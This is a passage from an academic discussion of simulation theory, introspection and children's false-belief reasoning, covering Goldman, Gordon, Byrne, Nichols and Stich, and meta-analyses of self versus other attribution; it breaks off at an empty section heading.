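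In *The Case for Simulation Theory*, Goldman and Shanton (2010) hold that simulation is the default method of mindreading but not the only one. They say it doesn't explain how people know their own current conscious states, though they think it does explain how people work out their own past and future states.

### The sweet box, step by step

For the question about the friend in the sweet-box experiment, Goldman's procedure has five steps.

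1. The child takes on her friend's situation in imagination. He sees a closed sweet box and has never looked inside. If she overlooks what he has and hasn't seen, she starts from the wrong place.
2. She sets aside, or "quarantines", her own knowledge that the box holds pencils. If she can't, that knowledge stays among her premises.
3. She runs her own reasoning on what is left and concludes, in pretence, that there are sweets inside. Little can go wrong here, since she drew the same conclusion in earnest a minute ago.
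4. She introspects the result and recognizes it as a belief that there are sweets in the box. A child who couldn't do this should also have trouble saying what she believes now.
5. She attributes the belief to her friend. If she loses track of whose situation she was imagining, she may attribute it to nobody, or take it for her own.

Goldman and Shanton attribute most of three-year-olds' trouble to the second step, because they are poor at holding back a response that comes readily to mind. They cite experiments in which many young three-year-olds correctly linked what someone had seen with what he knew, so children of that age seem capable of the first step. Even four-year-olds, who usually pass the standard tests, have difficulty when the character with the false belief wants to avoid a box instead of finding it. They understand both false belief and avoidance by then, which suggests that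 the task overloads them.

On this account, the child also has to simulate her own earlier belief, because it is a past state. She imagines the box as it looked before anyone opened it, and again has to ignore her knowledge that it contains pencils. Simulation theory therefore also predicts the parallel errors about self and other that Gopnik took as evidence for the theory-theory.

Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, complain that theorists on all sides offer little more than boxes, arrows and verbal argument. They sketch a procedure for simulating another mind in a computer architecture called Polyscheme. The system classifies the other person as an agent and sets up an imagined world in which the system and that person are identical. It looks for differences between itself and the person, overrides its own belief wherever it finds one, and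 then draws inferences in the imagined world. Beliefs about the real world carry over with reduced certainty, so that an override doesn't produce a contradiction. Any belief the system fails to override stays as it was, which would explain how a three-year-old's own belief about the pencils gets into her answer.

When Polyscheme reports its own present beliefs, it runs the same procedure on a world in which it is identical with itself, so it finds no differences and overrides nothing. Self-report is then the easiest case of simulation, whereas for Goldman it is a separate capacity that simulation needs. Bello and Guarini also observe that no version of simulation theory makes clear how a person selects the pretend inputs, which is a bigger problem for Goldman than it first appears.

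### Harris on what children learn to set aside

The psychologist Paul Harris used simulation to explain how children's understanding of other minds develops. Two-year-olds can pretend that a banana is a telephone, so they already have some of the imagination that simulation requires. On Harris's account, they get better at setting aside their own situation. A child who imagines being someone else starts from two defaults, the world as it is and her own attitude to it. She has to change only her attitude to understand that a friend wants a biscuit she dislikes, but to understand that he thinks a box of pencils contains sweets, she must also imagine the world differently from how she knows it to be. This would explain why children understand desires earlier than false beliefs.

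But a child who treats a banana as a telephone has already imagined the world as different, so Harris needs to explain why she can't do the same when asked what her friend will think. Perhaps in play she chooses the pretence and nothing competes with it, while in the experiment she has just seen the pencils and an adult is asking what is in the box. Perner had suggested that three-year-olds use a single concept for both pretending and believing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris replied that children of that age readily tell the two apart by context.

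### How introspection could tell a belief from a wish

The fourth step needs a mechanism that can identify both what a state is about (its content) and what type of state it is. Goldman thinks the mechanism copies the content. The words "there are sweets in the box" could go straight from the child's belief into her report of it. The mechanism can't copy the type, because the report is always a belief, even when it is about a wish or a fear.

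Most philosophers think a state is a belief because of its causal role, which includes responding to evidence and combining with desires to produce decisions. A mechanism that examined only the state itself couldn't observe what it would do in other circumstances. In 1993 Goldman proposed that people recognize types of mental state by how the states feel, much as someone who wakes with a headache recognizes it without knowing its cause.

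Identifying one's own mental states by how they feel works well for headaches but badly for attitudes. Many philosophers deny that believing feels like anything. Even if it does, each type of attitude would need its own feeling, so hoping for rain would have to feel different from expecting, fearing or supposing it. And if people can introspect states that aren't conscious at the time, they can't be doing it by how those states feel. Goldman raised these objections himself in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, where he adopted a different view.

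He now proposed that introspection responds to neural properties of the state, roughly as a sense organ responds to light, and labels the state in an "introspective code". Similarly, a vending machine identifies a pound coin by its size and weight, even though what makes it a pound coin is how people treat it. This works only because nearly all pound coins, and few other things, have that size and weight. Beliefs would likewise need to share a neural feature that desires and intentions mostly lack.

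Goldman didn't identify such a feature. He cited evidence that different sensations have dedicated circuits, but conceded that attitudes probably don't. He replied that such circuits belong to the "front end" of a mental event, and that introspection has nothing to do with the front end. That may justify looking for the feature elsewhere, but it gives us no reason to think the feature exists.

Simulation adds its own difficulty. The mechanism has to classify the child's pretend belief about the sweets as a belief, or she would have nothing to attribute to her friend, but she mustn't conclude that she believes it herself. Pretend and real beliefs would therefore have to share one detectable feature and differ in another. Gordon's version of simulation avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use introspection, but *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* points out that it is hard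 to see how his method would work for hopes.

### When one's own knowledge leaks in

If people understand others by running their own minds on adjusted inputs, many of their mistakes should come from adjusting too little. Adults and children do overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A teacher who knows the solution to a puzzle is likely to underestimate how hard it is for her pupils. The three-year-old who says her friend will expect pencils makes a more extreme version of the same mistake.

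Goldman and Shanton find similar errors in what people say about their own past and future. In one experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, volunteers took a short geography quiz and could choose either the answers or a chocolate bar. Before the quiz people preferred the chocolate, and after it they preferred the answers. Others who only predicted their choices thought they would want the chocolate both times. They had apparently imagined having taken the quiz but relied on their present curiosity, which was slight. People make similar errors about the past, as their recollections of pain, grief and political opinions drift towards what they feel or think now.

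The case of WBA, a patient with brain damage, shows that the second step of the procedure can fail by itself. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, describes the tests that Dana Samson and colleagues gave him. WBA did badly on false-belief tasks when he knew where the hidden object was, but well when he didn't and so had no knowledge of its location to suppress. He also failed general tests of inhibition that didn't involve other minds.

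All this fits simulation theory, but it fits other theories too, because anyone who uses general knowledge to work out another person's belief also has to keep her own belief from interfering. Alan Leslie, who thinks children have an innate mindreading mechanism, proposed that this mechanism attributes true beliefs by default and that young children can't yet suppress the default. His theory predicts that a child who isn't simulating anyone will also answer "pencils".

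Goldman and Shanton offer one finding that they think the theory-theory can't explain. People remember a visit to the dentist faster when lying down than when standing with their hands on their hips. They argue that posture should make no difference to someone applying a theory, but would help someone re-enacting the visit. They may be right, but lying down could also just remind people of the dentist's chair, and the finding is about remembering one's own experience, not understanding anyone else's.

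### Shared activity in the brain

Much of the enthusiasm for simulation theory came from neuroscience. Researchers found neurons in the brains of macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. In 1998 Vittorio Gallese and Goldman suggested that these "mirror neurons" might be part of a mechanism for simulation. Later evidence concerned emotions. Damage to the amygdala reduces fear and also makes it harder to recognize fear in faces, and damage to the insula does the same for disgust.

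Goldman calls this kind of mirroring low-level mindreading, to distinguish it from the deliberate, imaginative kind in the sweet-box example. He accepts that matching someone else's state isn't enough for mindreading. The observer must also attribute the state to the other person on the basis of her own. Saxe argues that no evidence meets both conditions at once.

Saxe objects that mirror neurons may represent only the outward action. In an experiment by Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues, the neurons responded when a hand reached behind a screen for an object, but not when it mimed the same reach with no object there. The monkeys had seen beforehand whether there was an object, so the neurons could have been tracking that. Saxe proposed a better test, in which a person sees an apple on a table, an experimenter removes it while only the monkey is watching, and the person then reaches for it.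 She predicted that the neurons would not respond, even though the person still intends to grasp an apple.

The evidence about fear has similar weaknesses. Patients with amygdala damage can still recognize fear from posture and social context, and they know what situations cause it. One of them, known as SM, recognized fearful faces normally when researchers told her to look at the eyes. She may have had difficulty because of where she looked, rather than because she felt no fear herself.

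Belief is the case that matters most for self-knowledge. Parts of the brain near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes become active when people think about a character's beliefs, and at least as active when people read a story in the second person and attribute a belief to themselves. Because these readers only imagined holding the belief, the shared activity reflects a way of attributing beliefs to both self and other. Simulation theory also predicts that people attribute beliefs to others by reusing whatever gives them their own beliefs. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare people acquiring a belief with the same people attributing that belief to someone else, and Saxe reported in 2009 that nobody had yet done so.

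Another patient, PF, had damage near this junction. In one task, a neighbour sees someone hide a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbour leaves, that person swaps the passport for scissors. Patients were asked what the neighbour thinks is in the box when he returns. The correct answer is the passport, but WBA nearly always said scissors and PF mostly said pizza. PF could say what was really in the box and passed the tests of inhibition, which suggests that having a belief, holding it back and attributing one to somebody else depend on different parts of the brain. But someone simulating the neighbour would also answer pizza if they imagined only what he sees now and forgot what he saw earlier. PF's mistakes are evidence that mindreading needs more than one's own beliefs and self-control, and Goldman doesn't deny that it does.

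### Errors that simulation does not predict

In an earlier paper, *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) granted that simulation theory easily explains the curse of knowledge, but objected that people make other mistakes too. When people draw the path of a rubber ring that shoots off the end of a spiral water slide, many draw it still curving in the air, and almost nobody draws it curving the other way. Someone who tested this with a scale model might be slightly wrong, but her errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. One-sided errors suggest that people are applying a mistaken theory of motion, and Saxe argued that people make one-sided errors about minds as well.

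Her best example comes from Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult see that one dish holds red and green beads and another holds yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag, under cover, and only the child knows that it is green. The adult can't know the colour, but when asked what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red, and none says yellow. A child who mistakenly attributed her own knowledge to the adult would say green, while one who simulated the adult properly would find that she couldn't tell. Saxe concludes that these children are using a crude rule that someone who doesn't know something gets it wrong. That seems the more natural explanation, though a defender of simulation could say that a child who is suppressing "green" has only "red" left.

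Adults have such rules too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in their marriage, and then how their spouse would answer. People took about equal credit for the good and the bad, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good. If they had simulated their spouse using their own even-handed judgement, they would have been about right. Saxe also points to people's surprise at Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. That is weaker evidence, because imagining an insistent experimenter doesn't put people under the pressure Milgram's participants felt, and that alone could make their simulation wrong.

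Stich and Nichols, who first used errors against simulation theory, later became more conciliatory. They proposed that people are presumably simulating when they predict others accurately and doing something else when they don't. Saxe disagrees because accurate predictions can also come from rough rules, which people keep precisely because they usually work.

It is hard to deny that people sometimes simulate. To predict what a competent friend will say 12 times 12 is, you do the multiplication yourself, and a theory of minds would not help much. In *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, Perner reported evidence that children don't simulate in typical false-belief tasks, but he also saw a consensus emerging that simulation is virtually necessary in some cases. Goldman can also accept the cases of the beads and the marriages, because he claims only that simulation is the default.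 Carruthers objects that this makes it too easy for simulation theory to win, since many of its opponents already agree that people sometimes simulate. They reject Goldman's further claim that introspection comes first.

### From one's own case to everyone else's

A long-standing objection to that claim is that a concept learned from one's own mind couldn't apply to anyone else's. Wittgenstein remarked that a person who imagines someone else's pain on the model of her own would have to imagine pain she doesn't feel on the model of pain she does. If a child's concept of belief is basically a label that her introspective mechanism attaches to some of her own states, it isn't clear what she means when she says her friend has a belief.

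Goldman has a reasonable answer to this. Someone who learns to recognize ferns in her own garden can wonder whether ferns grow on an island she will never visit, because her concept picks out a kind of plant and not just the plants she has seen. Similarly, if a person's introspective label picks out a kind of state, her friend can be in that kind of state whether or not she can detect it. Goldman also allows people to add general knowledge about causes and effects to the introspective core of the concept.

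It is harder to say where that knowledge comes from, and the choice of pretend inputs matters to this question. Goldman concedes that a person needs some theory to choose them. She needs more theory to explain an action after the fact, because she has to think of beliefs and desires that might have led to it and try them out, and the candidates are endless. Carruthers argues that if this knowledge is innate, or if children get it by observing others, Goldman's view is no longer distinct from a theory-theory that allows for simulation. To keep introspection primary, Goldman has to say that children learn how beliefs and desires work from their own case.

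Carruthers finds this implausible because quick and slow learners would then acquire the knowledge at very different ages, and he thinks they don't. But the evidence is so plentiful that most children might have enough of it by four anyway. Some studies, such as those of infants who have worn a blindfold, suggest that children learn about other people from their own experience. However, they may be learning a general fact, that people with covered eyes can't see, and then applying it as a theory.

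### What introspection would be for

Goldman also needs to explain why introspection evolved. He can't call it a by-product of mindreading, as Carruthers does with self-knowledge, because on his account mindreading depends on it. He could reply that this dependence gives introspection a share in the benefits of mindreading, since an animal that simulates others gains little unless it can identify the mental state that results. But then introspection would have brought no social benefit until the animal could also imagine being someone else, so either the two abilities evolved together or introspection first had some other use.

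Planning is the most promising candidate. Goldman and Shanton suggest that people often decide what to do by imagining an option and noticing how they feel about it, and that this simple method may have evolved early. Someone who imagines a third slice of cake and feels slightly sick can decline it. But an animal could do the same without any concept of a feeling, as long as the nausea put it off the food. Planning of this sort explains why imagination would have evolved before mindreading, but it only requires responding to one's own states. The fourth step of Goldman's procedure requires the child to recognize a state as a belief, and Goldman still has to explain how that ability would have helped an animal that couldn't yet read other minds.

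## Accounts that make neither capacity the source of the other

Goldman has to explain introspection because his version of simulation theory depends on it. In Robert Gordon's version, people can find out what they believe without looking inward, and can understand others without first learning anything about themselves.

### Asking about the world instead of the mind

Gordon's account of self-knowledge relies on an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asked Evans whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would consider the state of the world, just as he would if asked whether there would be one, rather than search his mind for a belief. Gordon calls this an ascent routine. A person who wants to know whether she believes that the shop is shut asks herself whether it is shut, and if her answer is yes, she puts "I believe that" in front of "the shop is shut".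 Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because one looks through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

People can use the same routine on others by pretending to be them. In the sweet-box experiment, Gordon's child imagines being her friend, much as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" now refers to him. As the friend, she asks what is in the box, answers "sweets", and so can say "I believe there are sweets in the box". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this involves no introspection. She hasn't examined a belief of her own, and she doesn't have to argue from her own case to his.

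The child still has to remember afterwards whose belief it was. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* describes Gordon as adding a kind of tag that marks the assertion as the other person's. If the child loses the tag, she will make the same mistake that can occur at Goldman's last step. Gordon has removed only the step before it, which needed an inner mechanism for recognizing beliefs.

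Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, extends the idea to what brains do automatically. A woman out walking plans her route around a puddle. When she sees another walker step to one side, her planning system works backwards from his step to a plan that would have produced it. It treats the puddle as a fact about the path, not as something that she or he believes. If he is looking at his phone and walks into the water, the system has to disconnect that fact when it reconstructs his plan. A false belief requires a further adjustment. Suppose a man hides treasure and someone moves it while he is away. To predict where he will look, the system must disconnect the new location and insert the old one as if it were a fact.

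Gordon compares this to video compression, which saves space by treating each frame as a copy of the previous one and recording only the changes. On his account, a person starts with a view that belongs to nobody in particular, rather than extending her own beliefs to other people. She separates her view from someone else's only when she has a reason to. The three-year-old who says that her friend will expect pencils has failed to separate the two views. Attributing knowledge should also be easier than attributing belief, since it requires no adjustment. Gordon cites 2021 work by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, which found that some young children and non-human primates can attribute knowledge but not belief, while no group shows the opposite pattern.

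This account is attractive, but a theory-theorist could accept most of it. Gordon adapted the idea of working backwards from actions from Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who thought of it as applying a theory of how people plan. They granted that simulation would explain their data equally well. Saxe also told Gordon she agreed that people usually explain actions by facts and mention beliefs only as corrections. Gordon's main argument against her is that storing a theory of planning would be wasteful when a brain could reuse its own planning system. That is a reason to prefer simulation if both accounts fit the data, though brains aren't always efficient.

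### Hopes, wishes and past beliefs

The ascent routine works best for present beliefs. Asking whether a team won yesterday may tell a fan whether she believes it won, but not whether she hopes so. The same problem arises in understanding others. In an example from *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, Sammy says "The Yankees will win" in despair. Gertrude could simulate him and arrive at the same sentence whether he was despairing, hoping or merely predicting, but she needs to know which before deciding whether to offer him champagne. Nichols and Stich add that some questions, such as "what are you thinking about?", don't supply a statement to check against the world.

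Beliefs that a person has given up are another problem. A child who has seen that the box holds pencils can't recover her earlier belief by asking what is in the box, because the answer is now "pencils". Gordon can answer, as Goldman does, that the child simulates her earlier self. Gordon's *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* includes a person's own past among the perspectives that she can imaginatively enter.

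Another objection is that someone could follow the routine without understanding what a belief is. A child could learn to put "I think" in front of her statements without realizing that thoughts can be wrong. Adults, too, often say "I believe he's at home" as a cautious way of saying that he is at home. These statements may be true, but someone who uses them this way isn't representing a mental state as a mental state, and so isn't engaged in metacognition. Gordon's routine is therefore a better explanation of why people's reports of their beliefs are reliable than of how people understand those reports.

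One reply to the problem of other attitudes is that people can express a state without detecting it. Someone in pain cries out, and later learns to say "that hurts" instead. A fan who would once have said "if only they'd won!" could likewise learn to say "I hope they won". John Michael defends a view of this kind in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, and cites a 2007 study by Navindra Persaud and colleagues. Participants chose between packs of cards and did better than chance, although they thought they were guessing, and they didn't bet more when they were right. Their bets improved when they first rated how well each pack would pay and said which one they would choose. Michael infers that they became aware of their hunches by thinking about the packs and their own behaviour rather than by introspecting. The study fits his view, but rating a pack could also have drawn participants'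 attention to a feeling that they then introspected.

### Byrne's rules

Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), treats the routine as an inference that follows the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p." A person can't reason from a premise without believing it, so whenever she follows the rule her conclusion is true. This holds even though the fact that it is raining in Lima, for example, is no evidence that anyone in particular believes it. It also holds when the premise is false. Someone who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told her so can correctly conclude that she believes it. The rule fails when she applies it to anyone else. Byrne can therefore explain, without supposing an inner sense, why people are more reliable about their own beliefs than about other people's, and why they use a method that works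 only for themselves.

The rule also helps explain a common way of not knowing what one believes. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes Pam, who can't recall her new colleague's name but remembers on the train home that it is Andy. She presumably believed it all along, but couldn't report the belief at the office because she couldn't retrieve the name. We would expect this if people know what they believe by considering the facts.

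Gertler argues in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that the method doesn't explain privileged access even to beliefs. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised one difficulty, that a person who asks whether p may make up her mind on the spot instead of finding out what she already thought. Byrne answers that she can often just recall the fact, such as where Barack Obama was born. But people can't always tell whether they are recalling an opinion or forming one. The students who wrote essays against their own view of tuition fees may have formed a new opinion, if they answered the questionnaire by considering whether higher fees would be bad. Transparency would then explain the results of those experiments without assuming self-interpretation or a failure of introspection.

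Byrne tries to extend the approach to desire. When asked whether he wants Indian food or sushi, he considers the food, the decor and the journey, not his own mind. He first suggests that a person believes she wants to do whatever is the best option. But someone might want to go to both restaurants, although only one can be best. She might also choose the Indian restaurant as the best of several bad options, to avoid offending a dull companion, and know that she doesn't want to go. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable". He points out that people usually decide whether an option is desirable by thinking about things like good food and a short walk, and seldom about their own desires, so she can judge an option desirable without already knowing that she desires it.

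The revised rule still has exceptions. A miserable man on a sofa knows that a bike ride in the sun would be lovely, and also knows that he doesn't want to go. Byrne's explanation of how he knows this is that he knows he intends to stay on the sofa, sees nothing good about staying there, and concludes that if he wanted to cycle he would be getting on his bike. This is plausible, but the man's wife could reason in the same way if she knew what he intended. Here Byrne's account relies on the kind of general knowledge about desire and action that people use to interpret others.

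It also requires the man to know his intention, and Byrne has another rule for that. A person who believes that she will do something concludes that she intends to, unless she thinks her belief rests on evidence. A student who expects to fail an exam because she skipped the lectures doesn't conclude that she intends to fail. *The Self-Knowledge of Combinatory States* (2024) proposes that people know states such as hope by knowing their components. If hoping for a career consists of wanting it and thinking it possible, the fan's question about her team no longer needs a separate routine. The approach can therefore cover much more than belief, but it seems to need more knowledge of minds the further it goes from belief.

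### A mechanism that copies

Nichols and Stich think that people detect their own attitudes in a much simpler way. Suppose a woman believes that the shop is shut. On their view, her store of beliefs, which they call the Belief Box, contains a representation with that content. When activated, a monitoring mechanism copies the representation, embeds the copy in "I believe that ___" and puts the result in the Belief Box. She now believes that she believes that the shop is shut. To detect a desire, the mechanism copies a representation from the Desire Box and embeds the copy in "I desire that ___". It puts this result in the Belief Box too, because the result is a belief about what she wants.

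This process doesn't require a theory of how minds work, and a programmer could easily make a computer do something similar with its memory. Nichols and Stich are less confident about perception, because how a quarry looks may involve more than a content that can be copied. They tentatively propose separate, more complicated mechanisms for perceptions.

Nichols and Stich leave reasoning about oneself to the theory of mind because a copy of a single attitude doesn't show what caused it or what it will lead to. They cite a 1966 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, in which people who took a dummy pill tolerated stronger electric shocks if told it would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. Most of them denied that this information had affected them. Through a monitoring mechanism, they could have known what they believed about the pill, but not that the belief was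 affecting their behaviour.

Nichols and Stich argue for their mechanism partly by criticizing the theory-theory of self-awareness. They consider three possibilities for what people might infer their own mental states from. In one, which they call the "crazy version", people use only their memories and what they perceive of their own behaviour and surroundings. Nichols and Stich raise the familiar objection that people can report their thoughts while sitting still, and they also cite experiments in which other evidence supported such reports. In one experiment, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They said they had run through part of the alphabet, and the more letters they reported running through, the longer they had taken.

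People may have further evidence about themselves that observers lack. Nichols and Stich complain that theory-theorists don't say what this evidence is. This was a fair criticism of Gopnik's "Cartesian buzz", but Carruthers has since answered it by citing inner speech, images and feelings.

The remaining possibility is that the theory of mind receives information about the beliefs and desires themselves. Nichols and Stich reply that the theory would then have nothing left to do. They are right if the information already identifies one state as a belief that the shop is shut and another as a desire that it be open. But if the information includes only the contents of the two states, something still has to determine which is the belief and which is the desire.

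### Which attitude is it?

The monitoring mechanism seems to avoid this problem because it labels each representation by where it came from. It can attach "I believe that" to whatever comes from the Belief Box without having to identify beliefs by how they feel or by any other property, just as a clerk can stamp every letter from one tray "paid" without opening the envelopes.

But Nichols and Stich say that putting a state in the Belief Box just means that it has the causes and effects typical of beliefs, so the boxes aren't places in the brain. The mechanism can't identify beliefs by their location unless the brain also stores or marks them separately. If it does, evolution could have connected the mechanism to the right store. Otherwise, the mechanism needs another way to tell that a state has the causal role of a belief, which is the problem Goldman faced. Copying explains well how people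 know what their attitudes are about, but the explanation of how they know which attitudes they have depends on an assumption about the brain that Nichols and Stich don't defend.

The problem gets worse with more attitudes. People distinguish hoping, fearing, doubting and suspecting, and it seems unlikely that each has its own box. Goldman suggests that introspection instead detects a few features that attitudes share, such as how certain the person is, whether the prospect is pleasant, and perhaps a bodily feeling. Hope would then involve a pleasant prospect that the person is unsure of, and despair an unpleasant one that the person is nearly certain of. Nichols and Stich could adopt this idea or treat hope as a combination of belief and desire, but either would make their mechanism less simple.

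They also allow the theory of mind to produce representations such as "I believe that p", and they don't say whether it or the monitoring mechanism prevails when the two conflict. This lets them explain children's mistakes about their own beliefs, but it also makes their theory harder to test, because they can attribute almost any mistake to the theory of mind.

Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, suggests a further connection between the two systems. People often attribute their own mental states to others, which Nichols considers a large and useful part of mindreading. If they do this by first detecting those states in themselves, mindreading often depends on self-knowledge, even though separate mechanisms are responsible for each. Gordon would explain the same habit without self-attribution, since a woman who knows about a puddle and assumes that another walker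 does too may not have considered that he might not.

### One faculty with two channels

The model with one mechanism and two modes of access also makes neither capacity the source of the other. A single faculty attributes mental states to oneself and to others, but it receives one's own attitudes through an inner channel. This is close to the third version of the theory-theory that Nichols and Stich criticized. The theory of mind has a role in this model because the faculty has to supply the concepts that turn an incoming attitude into a judgement such as "I want to leave".

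Nichols and Stich say that if damage could destroy the inner channel and spare the rest, this view is the same as their own theory. But the two seem to differ, because only their theory allows that a person could still detect her own attitudes after the faculty for understanding others had failed.

Carruthers's view is also closer to the two-channel account than the label "mindreading-prior" suggests. He holds that the mindreading faculty can draw on a person's own inner speech, images and feelings, which no observer can perceive. He and the two-channel theorist therefore agree that the faculty has extra information when people interpret their own minds.

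Two-channel theorists and Carruthers disagree about whether that information includes the attitudes themselves. When the man in the living room decides to fetch his book, a two-channel theorist can say that his faculty receives the decision and only has to classify it. Carruthers says the faculty has to infer the decision from images and silent words. Because these images and words arrive by the same route as sights and sounds, his account doesn't need a channel that evolved for self-knowledge.

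This difference should show up when the evidence is misleading. Suppose an experimenter could make someone hear "I'll take the train" in her inner speech just after she had decided to drive. On Carruthers's theory, she should tend to conclude that she had decided to take the train, unless other images or feelings suggested otherwise. If her faculty also received the decision itself, she should usually know that the words were wrong. If brain damage left someone unable to know what she had decided, but she still had normal inner speech, images and feelings and still understood other people, that would also be good evidence for a private channel. Carruthers could not attribute her loss to poor evidence, because she would have all the evidence that he thinks anyone has.

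## Children's reports of their own and other people's false beliefs

Gopnik based her claim that people infer their own mental states largely on children's mistakes. Nichols and Stich report that in her 1988 sweet-box experiment with Astington, children who answered correctly about an absent friend, Nicky, tended to answer correctly about themselves. According to Barreau (1999), 70% of three-year-olds say they had thought the box held pencils.

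Gopnik and Astington connected these answers with a third ability, telling how a thing looks from what it is, which psychologists test with objects such as a sponge made to look like a rock. Young children who have touched the sponge and know what it is say that it also looks like a sponge. Moll and Tomasello (2011) note that success on such tests correlates with success on false-belief tasks, and that even extensive training in what "looks like" and "really is" mean doesn't easily correct the mistake in three-year-olds. All of these questions may require a child to understand that a mind can represent a thing as other than it is. Bloom and German (2000) quote Wimmer and Weichbold's conclusion that children can't attribute beliefs to themselves or anyone else until they are about four.

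In 1994 Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argued that the parallel extends well beyond false belief. They collected studies of six kinds of mental state and compared the ages at which children start to succeed.

| Mental state | Other people's | The child's own |
|---|---|---|
| Pretence | Before 3 | Before 3 |
| Imagination | Before 3 | Before 3 |
| Perception (what someone can see) | Before 3 | Before 3 |
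| Desire | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Source of a belief | After 4 | After 4 |
| False belief | After 4 | After 4 |

Gopnik and Meltzoff found the result for desire especially striking because desire comes in the middle of the sequence both when children report their own states and when they report other people's. Two abilities might appear at the same age by coincidence, but the same coincidence across six kinds of state at three different stages would be odd.

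### The 2001 meta-analysis

Answers to two questions can be correlated even if one question is harder for everybody. Early studies gave conflicting results about which was harder. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, notes that the children in Gopnik and Astington's study did better on the question about Nicky, whereas Perner and colleagues had found a year earlier that children did better on the question about themselves. Samples often had only 16 to 20 children, too few to settle the matter.

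Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled results from 178 studies described in 77 reports. The studies included 591 conditions, each consisting of one group of children who took one version of a task. At two and a half, children got more than 80% of the questions about other people's false beliefs wrong. They reached 50% correct at three years and eight months, and by four they were reliably above chance. The odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with each year of age. The youngest children systematically answered with what was actually true instead of what the other person believed. If they had been guessing, they would have been right half the time, because there were nearly always two possible answers.

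To compare self and other fairly, Wellman and colleagues had to leave out most of their data. Researchers ask children about their own false beliefs only in tasks with a misleading box or object, and only after the child has been surprised by it herself. Wellman and colleagues therefore compared these questions only with questions about another real person in the same kinds of task, where the child had also seen a demonstration or helped to set up the trick. This left 117 conditions about the self and 118 about someone else. Results for the two did not differ significantly, and among the youngest children they were virtually identical.

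### Why this is a problem for self-first accounts

On a self-first account, a child works out what another person believes by drawing on access to her own beliefs. She can have that access and still be wrong about the other person, so some children should know what they themselves had thought but not what someone else will think. The question about the self should therefore be easier at some age. Wellman and colleagues found no such age. They also thought it awkward for simulation theorists that children are ever systematically wrong about their own beliefs, but they said neither finding was decisive.

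This argument assumes that a child with first-person access could introspect what she used to think. Goldman and Shanton deny this because they hold that people have to simulate their own past states as well as other people's, so the two questions should be about equally hard. The parallel therefore counts against accounts on which a child can introspect a belief she has given up, but not against Goldman's.

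The two questions also may not be equally hard at every age. In the 2001 analysis, the effect of age on the gap between self and other just missed statistical significance. Sobel later analysed results from 91 papers, from the 37 papers in which the same children answered both questions, and from 1,231 children his own laboratory had tested. In all three analyses, young three-year-olds did slightly better on the question about themselves, and older four-year-olds did slightly better on the question about someone else.

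The effect is small enough that most experiments would miss it. When Sobel drew simulated experiments from his laboratory's data, even those with 200 three-year-olds and 200 four-year-olds detected the crossover less than half the time. His laboratory had always asked about the other person first, but the pattern also held in studies that used the opposite order. The early lead for self-reports fits a self-first theory, but that theory would not have predicted the reversal, and a theory-theory like Gopnik's would not have predicted either one.

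### A belief the child has given up

Nichols and Stich think that people detect their current beliefs with a monitoring mechanism, so they have to explain why a child with this mechanism would say that she had thought there were pencils in the box. They answer that she has two conflicting sources of information about her past belief. When she first sees the box, the mechanism produces the belief "I believe that there are sweets in the box", which she later stores as a memory of what she believed. When the experimenter asks about that belief, she also uses her theory of mind to infer an answer. At three, she tends to infer that people believe what she herself believes, so she concludes "I believed that there were pencils in the box". If her memory is weak, she gives this mistaken answer.

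Harris had made a similar point in defence of simulation theory. The question about the self is partly a test of memory, and it is hard because the child has to set aside what she now knows in order to report what she used to think.

Nichols and Stich admit that their explanation would look contrived without independent reason to think the memory was weak. For this they cite an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie. A child hid a biscuit, someone moved it while the child was behind a screen, and the child then looked for it in the wrong place. Some children then watched a video of themselves doing this. When they saw themselves searching, they were asked why they were looking there and where they had thought the biscuit was. For others, the experimenters rewound the tape too far, pretending it was an accident, so that these children saw another child make the same mistake and answered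 the same questions about her. Children who watched themselves were much more likely to mention a false belief.

This is good evidence against the idea that young children lack the concept of a false belief. A child without the concept couldn't apply it to herself, however well she remembered what had happened. The evidence is less of a problem for Carruthers, because a child who watches herself on the tape may also remember picturing the biscuit in its hiding place or being surprised not to find it. She has no such memories of the other child, so her mindreading faculty would have more evidence to interpret in her own case. The video could have helped by reviving a memory of the belief itself, as Nichols and Stich suppose, or by reviving memories from which she could infer the belief.

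Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew all along what one has just learned, also suggests that memory matters. Sobel cites a 2007 study in which Daniel Bernstein and colleagues measured this bias in preschool children. The bias was related to the children's scores on sets of false-belief tasks that included questions about themselves, but not significantly to their scores on a set that asked only about other people. Sobel suggests the bias could explain why older children fall behind on the question about themselves, since in later work four-year-olds showed more of it than three-year-olds. This explanation is still speculative because that difference was marginal at best.

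### Remembering what one said

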